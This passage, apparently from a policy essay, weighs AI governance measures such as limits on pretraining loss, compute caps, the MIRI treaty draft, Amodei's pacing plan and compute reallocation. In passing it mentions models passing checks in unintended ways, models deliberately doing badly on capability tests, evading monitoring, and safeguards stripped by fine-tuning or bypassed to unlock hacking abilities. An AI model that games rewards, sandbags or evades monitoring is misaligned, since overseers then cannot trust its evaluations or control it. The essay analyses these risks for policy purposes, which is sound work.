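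The rule would have had two weak points. Its 10^26 threshold would have exempted most of the Claude models of 2026, and it would not have stopped spies, because only security helps against theft. It could still have stopped an American company from placing its weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, which is a real benefit.

### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The main argument for restricting this is that nobody can undo it. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own computers, it can block the ability or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the company can't fix or withdraw the copies, and anyone who has one can train the safeguards away. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to do this.

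Gomes replies that this problem isn't unique to open models. The researchers who removed a model's safeguards with ten examples did so on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the service that lets customers adapt it. That is true, but OpenAI could close the customer's account or change the service the next day, while Meta has no such control over a model people have already downloaded.

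Gomes is more convincing on what people would do without open weights. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer GPUs. A hospital or ministry elsewhere can either adapt an open model on its own servers or send its data abroad. If the United States and Europe stopped publishing weights, many users would turn to Chinese models or unofficial copies, and Western regulators would see less of what those users do. Gomes supports this with a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. But the survey covered public chatbots and similar tools, so although it shows that people get around bans at work, it provides hardly any evidence about open weights.

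Restriction also reduces outside scrutiny of the models themselves. Anyone can give an open model the kind of examination Casper and colleagues want, without asking permission. The company behind a closed model chooses who examines it and, as METR's assessment shows, may also choose what they can publish.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 review by the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights and found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time. That was reasonable for the models of 2024. Later models should be compared with what people can already download. Even a very capable model adds little danger if similar ones are already available, but a new model could be the first open one able to help a novice make a pathogen. Because releasing such a model would be a permanent mistake,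 this argues for testing models before release rather than a general ban.

### Loss as a speed limit

Inspecting models and guarding their weights don't slow development, but Jakub Pachocki's proposal might, because it would have developers stop when a measurement taken from the model during training reached a set limit.

The measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly the raw model predicts text. For each token of a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is:

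loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A token the model gave a 90% chance adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one it gave a 50% chance adds about 0.69. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.69 therefore means a perplexity of about 2, so the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a fair coin toss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's abilities mostly draw on what it learns by predicting text, so developers should track how well it predicts. OpenAI published the loss (prediction error) of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop in loss from GPT-4o's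 0.904 to 0.70 would take more than nine years at the old rate and about sixteen months at the new one.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes that developers agree both on common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and on what they must achieve before crossing each one. His example of such an achievement, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

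A limit on loss has one large advantage over a limit on FLOP, which is that it wouldn't go out of date, at least as pretraining improves. If a better method trains the same model with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP count falls tenfold but the loss doesn't change. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss to compute for this reason.

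Comparing loss between companies is harder because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. A company that cuts the passage into 250 tokens reports 0.8 per token, and one that cuts it into 400 reports 0.5. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are if loss were measured per token. Dividing by characters gives both models in the example the same score, 0.2, but the companies would also have to use the same test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare one fairly easily.

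### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he raised three objections to loss as a limit.

His main objection is that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, so a limit just below it would have allowed all three and shown no progress between them, although their capability scores rose each time. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that a cap on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Loss roughly indicates the least a model can do, and later training can add a great deal.

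In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open reasoning models to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on loss would at best halve the speed of progress. The true effect would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Even so, stretching a year of progress to nearly two would give anyone trying to make the models safe much more time.

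Kaplan also objects that developers could get around a limit on loss by deliberately making their model's loss worse, which is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, making its loss infinite, but it would be almost as useful as before. An auditor would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to recover hidden capabilities. So a limit on loss can't replace inspection, because enforcing it requires inspectors with deep access.

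The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it in ways nobody wanted. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection deserves weight, but companies are already expanding reinforcement learning as fast as they can, so a limit may add only modestly to it.

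Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument too, since a crude per-token limit would stop its models first. But OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's main point, and Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" already allows for the measures Kaplan wants to add to loss. These are the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They cover much of what loss doesn't measure, but each is easier to dispute than a single number. A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test.

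Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more about methods that companies discover but do not yet use, which could leak or produce a sudden jump when the limit is lifted.

### What the intrusion costs

Each of these measures gives outsiders valuable information. Even a loss figure, the least sensitive kind, shows competitors where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki concedes. Training methods are far more valuable. Anthropic's best models now depend more on efficient methods than on enormous training runs, so an evaluator who takes those methods to a rival could harm the company more than one who reveals how many chips it owns.

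Copies of the weights are the greatest security risk. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, and five governments each insist on holding a copy that they guard equally well. The chance that at least one copy leaks rises to about 11% a year. No inspection justifies that added risk, because it can be avoided. Casper and colleagues describe how the developer can run the auditors' analyses on its own machines and return the results, so the weights never leave the building.

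Besides the risk of theft, a government with a copy of a model could use it. An intelligence agency might want an unreleased model that is good at hacking, especially one without safeguards, and a safety inspection would be a convenient way to get it. The law should therefore give the safety regulator a right to test models but not to keep them or pass them on.

Officials could also misuse the power to judge. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that independent assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk, and that the government set a maximum. It concedes that a malicious government could abuse such a system more easily than a compute rule, which would apply to all frontier companies equally. Risk estimates depend partly on judgment, so an official who dislikes a company can look for an assessor who agrees. The proposal would average several assessors'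 estimates, using the same weights for every company, but this helps only if the government can't replace assessors whose answers it dislikes.

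## Judging caps on training

Pachocki's limits would bind only the developers that agreed to them. A legal cap would forbid some training runs even if the developer had reported them, secured the weights and passed every test. A milder law would let the government delay or block particular runs. No country has tried a general cap on training, so the evidence consists of draft treaties, forecasting models and a few voluntary delays by companies.

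### The ban above 10^24 FLOP

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders think that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are:

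- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- a ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further
- registration and monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation they would need almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the registration rule should make a banned training run impractically slow on unmonitored chips.

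Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show officials its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

People could keep using existing models. The draft would also let the treaty's chief official update outdated thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

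The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think the cap would fail without it, and the arithmetic supports them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^22, and so need no approval, in a little over four years. At the sixfold rate used earlier, this would happen in about two and a half years.

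A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. These methods might expose a large secret programme, but they would probably miss a few people working on a good idea.

### Why the limit is so low

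The EU's threshold is ten times higher than this ban's and California's is a hundred times higher, and crossing either one only triggers legal duties. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Setting the limit too high may be a permanent mistake, whereas the benefits lost by setting it too low could be restored by raising it later. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

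They also expected methods to improve while governments negotiated, so that a 10^24 FLOP training run would produce a more capable model by the time the treaty took effect. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models suggests they were right to allow for this.

Another reason was to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. Scher and colleagues count AI that can "substantially automate AI development" as dangerous in this sense. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research suggests that developers are close to building such AI, if they haven't already. A treaty that mainly limits training may therefore already need rules on how developers use their existing models for research.

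People who agree on the need for a cap have proposed thresholds that differ by as much as a factor of a million. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which include a limit. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier proposals with thresholds as low as 10^21.

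A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have prevented little of the AI progress made in 2026, because most of that year's Claude models were trained with a tenth of that or less. A cap low enough to prevent that progress would also ban a lot of ordinary work.

### What the limits would catch

The ban would cover models that companies already offer to the public without any known catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B is also over the limit, though it is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. Under the ban, nobody could train a replacement for any of these models at the same scale.

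The monitored range extends to much smaller training runs. Even GPT-3 would have needed approval from both governments. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, which is within the budget of many university departments. A Chinese inspector could then veto an American doctoral student's project, and an American inspector could do the same in China.

The registration rule would cover every supercomputer, including those used to forecast the weather, and even a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most owners of this hardware will never train a language model.

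Scher and colleagues would let officials make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work they judged safe, even when the training exceeded the compute level at which the ban applies. This would help specialised models most. A general model that doctors, programmers and novelists all use would be hard to exempt, because training that improves its medical answers may also improve its other abilities.

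Some powerful techniques would still escape the compute limits. One pass of the R1 distillation described earlier would take less than a tenth of the amount of compute at which monitoring is required. Only the ban on research could cover training on that scale.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states might build it first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can make it safe. The essay instead outlines a federal law for frontier developers. They would have to submit to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, and assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block any release, training run or internal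 use that posed an unacceptable risk.

The law would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. The aim is to keep AI systems from building successive generations of AI faster than people can follow.

None of this requires a FLOP limit, so better training methods would not make the law obsolete. But someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. A developer could present a large advance as a series of small ones, none big enough to start the period set by the law.

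Amodei would keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and Shavell's analysis would also support this position, because regulators will miss some dangers.

Blocking risky models works only if someone recognises the risk in time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company's discoveries can also leak before it trains a model that an assessor would block.

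Westover's other main worry is that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors under pressure to let work continue might approve models on weak evidence, and the company would then carry on with official approval. Assessors might also block work for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

These are good reasons not to rely on case-by-case blocking alone, but weaker reasons to withhold the power to block, since without it the company that profits from going ahead still makes the decision.

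### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of this plan. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. The company also adopted a waiting period of 14 days, not the recommended 60 to 90. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

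Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

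The delay is so short because the company continues its research while pretraining is on hold. If research makes training six times as efficient each year, six more weeks of it make the January run about 23% more efficient than the November run would have been. The resulting model is better, which makes up for nearly all the lost time, and the company has also kept improving its methods for the models after that.

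Amodei's description can still be right about competition, because a rival that trains on schedule may have the best model for six weeks. Besides slowing progress, the delay is also meant to improve security. Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and better protection for the next model's weights would be worth having even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities.

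A waiting period slows progress more because researchers have to use an older model until it ends, and this happens again with each generation. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued the practice.

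### Moving compute from research to customers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's chips that it uses to make AI more capable. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safety research and misuse monitoring each rise from 4% to 11%, and the rest is idle.

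Reallocating chips from training to serving customers is attractive because the company keeps the chips and earns money from them. Customers get more use of current models, whereas a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP takes future models away from them. Reallocation also covers the experiments that make later models cheaper to train, which a cap on single runs does not.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI systems becomes extremely fast. They think this is not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

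Enforcing the limit would require a company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows. That would still be about a third of what it used before. No auditor has tested the system on a company with a reason to hide something.

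Defining capabilities research may be harder than counting chips. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and they admit many cases are borderline. Under this definition, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably would probably count against a company's research allowance. A narrower definition would let companies relabel ordinary research as safety work.

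Amodei's waiting period needs similar records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break nearly any limit on research by using compute that nobody monitors. An auditor who doesn't know what the chips are doing can't tell whether a new model has started work on its successor.

The economist Li Gan questions whether the extra compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator divides a company's compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research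 lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

This is nearly the reverse of Dean and Larsen's plan, which gives customers more. But Gan's regulator is not allowed to delay any capability beyond a set deadline, which limits how much slowing down could achieve. The result also depends on extra compute producing useful safety knowledge at the assumed rate. It is a good argument for spending more on safety now, but weaker evidence on whether a longer delay would be worthwhile.

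The table compares what the measures would achieve. The first four rows are estimates from the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown. The milestones differ slightly. The last two rows are aims. One is the group's own Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

| Measure | Delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
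| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15% limit on research compute | About a year | Intelligence explosion |
| Plan A | Until 2040 | Superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Decades, if needed | Superintelligence |

### The premises of the case for a cap

Supporters of a cap can put their argument like this:

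1. Training ever more capable models at full speed carries a serious risk of a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. More time would let people reduce that risk.
3. Rivals would also slow down, or at least would not overtake those who did.
4. So a cap would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
5. The reduction is worth the benefits that a cap would delay and the other costs it would impose.
6. So governments should impose a cap.

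Critics mostly reject one of the first three premises. Those who think the risk is tiny, or too uncertain to act on, reject the first. Scher and colleagues use a 10% chance of extinction, far above the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave in the tournament described earlier.

The smaller the risk, the larger the share of it a delay must remove to be worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay cost the United States $1 trillion, including the value of lives lost while new medicines were late. On the American figures used earlier, the delay would be worth the cost if it cut each resident's risk of death by three in ten thousand. If the risk is 10%, the delay would have to remove only 0.3% of it. If the risk is 0.38%, the delay would have to remove about 8% of it, which is a large reduction for one year but not an absurd one.

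### Whether the time would help

Amodei and the MIRI researchers both take the risk seriously, so they disagree mostly about the second premise. Amodei thinks developers can make the risk "very small" with the right choices, and wants to slow down enough to make those choices. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes careful work will solve the problem, which Amodei asserts more than argues. Lifland expects that a slowdown would need to last many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligence safe.

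Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year pause might not be enough. They also doubt that AI systems could do the safety research quickly, because any system able to solve the safety problem may be too capable to trust. This is a fair warning against relying on automated research, but it also makes the value of a pause less certain, since human researchers might not solve the problem even in twenty years.

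A long pause would also limit safety research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they couldn't check whether their methods worked on more capable ones. A law that delayed each new generation would let them learn from each one, though it would also let the danger grow.

Ending the pause could also be dangerous. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips, so if a government lifted the cap after ten years, developers might jump at once to far larger training runs. The coalition could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps, provided it still controlled the chips. If the treaty collapsed instead, the jump could be more dangerous than steady progress without a cap would have been.

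Leicht is more sympathetic to slowing down than to stopping, but complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means. The table supports this complaint, since the measures that people call pacing involve delays ranging from a few days to fourteen years.

### Whether rivals would comply

Scher and colleagues accept that the third premise fails for a country acting alone. They estimate that if only America halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their treaty therefore starts with export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and allows stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project. They admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it at the time of writing.

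The coalition would also have to catch secret violations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates by simulation that the hardware needed to evade a limit would cost about $1.6 million for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

A country that slows down its AI development may lose less of its lead than expected. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies made slower progress, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable methods to steal. Nobody knows how large this effect is.

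However, the American advantage in compute might be less useful than the total implies. Parrack considers how China could pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research now to show Beijing that it was serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This plan is more flexible than a fixed cap, but announcing that research will resume if talks fail gives a rival some reason to wait.

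A short delay required by law would not need China's agreement. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two to five months of an American lead that Dan Wang put at six to nine months, even if Chinese developers did not slow down. A legal delay would also bind every American frontier developer equally, which Anthropic's voluntary wait can't do. A year's delay from a limit on research compute could use up the whole lead, so a government that also wanted to stay ahead would need either China's agreement or good evidence that Chinese progress was slowing too.

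## Weighing the objection that compute controls extend state power

Someone could believe that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prevent a catastrophe and still oppose it because governments could use its inspectors and registers to extend their power. Much milder controls also draw this objection, because people now need computers for almost everything.

The complaint combines five claims, and people often use evidence for one of them to argue for another:

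- **Surveillance:** monitoring computation exposes private activity.
- **Liberty:** people have a right to own and use computers, so the state must justify any limit.
- **Expansion:** a control aimed at a fixed ability has to cover smaller and smaller computers as training methods improve.
- **Discretion:** officials will use vague powers against companies they dislike.
- **Capture:** large companies, or the state itself, will use the rules to entrench their power.

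### Surveillance

People keep their medical records, bank details and private messages on computers. Sastry and colleagues concede that monitoring almost any computation could therefore reveal something private, and that a central store of such records would attract hackers.

Their main reply is that compute controls concern very few chips. They estimated that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule for AI chips would not apply to the chips in phones, laptops and washing machines.

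The 1% figure may be out of date, because production of AI chips has grown enormously. Phone and computer makers ship well over a billion devices a year, most with fairly advanced processors. If factories made 10 to 20 million data-centre AI chips in 2026, which is only a rough guess, the share would now be 1 or 2%, and the rule would still leave out about 98% of high-end chips.

A better objection is that the share of chips is the wrong measure of privacy. In 2022 few people shared private matters with AI systems running on data-centre chips. Now people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a small number of chips handles all those conversations. The effect on privacy therefore depends on which facts about the chips a regulator collects.

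Most proposals collect routine information, mainly the usage records that cloud companies already keep. Ansari also describes identity checks, which would add who owns and runs the customer and what it says it wants the chips for. In one scheme, the cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the warning came at a tenth of it, a customer would trigger the warning only after renting about 7 million H100-hours, costing about $14 million.

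But a customer can split its work between several cloud companies. To catch that, a regulator has to combine the companies' records, which gives one office a list of who computes how much and where. Software that guesses the type of work from such records would also raise many false alarms, as the earlier example showed, and each would force an innocent customer to explain itself to an official.

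The objection that compute controls enable surveillance is weak against a duty on a few frontier developers to report their training runs. It is stronger against a pooled register of cloud customers, and very strong against any rule that lets officials read what people ask a model. Compute controls do not require that power, so a legislature can forbid it without reducing safety.

### Liberty

Even if monitoring exposed nothing private, a libertarian would still object that people use computers to write, publish, trade and do research, so a limit on computing limits all of these. Programmers also don't need permission to try something new, which is partly why software has added so much to the economy. On this view the state may sometimes restrict computing, but it must first show that the restriction is justified.

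Montana made this view law in 2025, and the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* describes the state as the first jurisdiction in the world to do so. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), limits on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." A compelling interest is one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's standard is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law.

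The Act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making the operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud
- protecting people from harmful deepfakes
- stopping nuisances from data centres

The list is open-ended, so preventing mass deaths would surely qualify even though it isn't listed. The Act's preamble also mentions warnings from industry leaders about powerful computing.

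Whether a rule passes depends mostly on whether it is "narrowly tailored". A duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP would probably pass, if it counted as a restriction at all, but requiring two governments to approve a $14,000 university experiment probably would not. A Montana town that banned data centres outright, as five Ohio communities did, would have to explain why a noise limit wasn't enough.

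The Act does less than its name suggests, because it binds only the state and its local governments. Federal export controls still apply in Montana. Similar measures proposed by legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio could not stop a federal rule either, nor could one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators.

A challenge to a federal rule would have to rely on the Constitution, and advocates usually cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The government classed encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. In May 1999, two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that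 cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the licensing rules made people get official permission before speaking. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion and allowed no court review.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. The panel had also stressed that much software is not expressive.

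The reasoning doesn't help a company that wants to buy 32,000 H100s, since buying a chip isn't a way of explaining an idea. It would help a researcher if Scher and colleagues' treaty forbade her to publish a better training method. Open weights fall in between, because people publish them but nobody can read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That seems right, because clear standards, deadlines and a right to go to court would have helped Bernstein even if Snuffle had not counted as speech.

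### Expansion

The claim that controls must expand is the only one of the five that rests on arithmetic. A fast gaming chip performs about 1.5×10^14 operations per second, slightly less than the rated speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090 from 2022. At 40% utilisation, over the roughly 3.15×10^7 seconds in a year, it performs:

1.5×10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 2×10^21 FLOP

A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today needs 50,000 times as much computation as one gaming chip can do in a year. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, after six years they will be 6^6, or about 47,000, times as efficient. One gaming chip could then train a model with the same abilities in about a year. A government that still wanted to control who could train such a model would have to control gaming computers.

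The result depends heavily on steady progress. A 50,000-fold gain would take about ten years at a threefold improvement per year, and a little under five at tenfold. Progress could also stop well short of that, since nobody knows how far training methods can improve.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the usual way of training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the chip has room for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Owners can move part of the model into the computer's main memory, but this slows training a lot. The calculation therefore assumes that a very small model can have the dangerous ability, which may be false for some abilities.

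Other simplifications make the estimate too long. Gaming chips will get faster. A hobbyist could also link ten of them, which would shorten the estimate by about fifteen months at a sixfold yearly gain. Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing in principle stops people from training on many linked gaming chips.

American chip controls have already covered a gaming card. The RTX 4090 was fast enough to fall under the October 2023 rules, despite their exemptions for consumer products, and Nvidia made a slower version for China.

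Supporters can reply that a rule aimed at the frontier never has to extend to gaming computers, even when they gain abilities that once required frontier hardware, though it eventually stops covering older dangerous abilities. Sastry and colleagues accept this and want society to use the most powerful computers, while governments can still control them, to build defences against what ordinary computers will be able to do later.

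So the expansion claim defeats any control meant to keep an ability out of everyone's hands permanently, but not one meant only to delay it. Scher and colleagues' draft shows how hard it is to make a control last while sparing ordinary owners. Its limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to about a hundred gaming chips, so ordinary owners are exempt for now, but keeping them exempt depends on the ban on research.

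### Discretion

Critics who distrust officials can cite a real case from June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

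The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards and unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could find.

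Outsiders can't tell who was right, and the government had published no standard for judging the facts. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. It was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have acted purely for safety, but a company in Anthropic's position could reasonably suspect other motives.

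The legal basis was also thin. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public comment. BIS had used the same tool to block chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals.

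The essay also questions whether answering a prompt is an export. The user never receives the model's weights or code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government's best counterargument is that a rival can use a model's replies to train another model with similar abilities, which is called distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

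The order took effect within hours and ended after 18 days, one week after a legal technology company sued. Before the withdrawal, Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any licensing system that lacked a basis in statute, but an order can do harm before a judge reviews it.

#### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a "voluntary" framework for developers to give the government early access to their models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The wider launch followed in July, after the administration reportedly approved it. Soon afterwards *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC article, reported that officials were deciding which companies could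 use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

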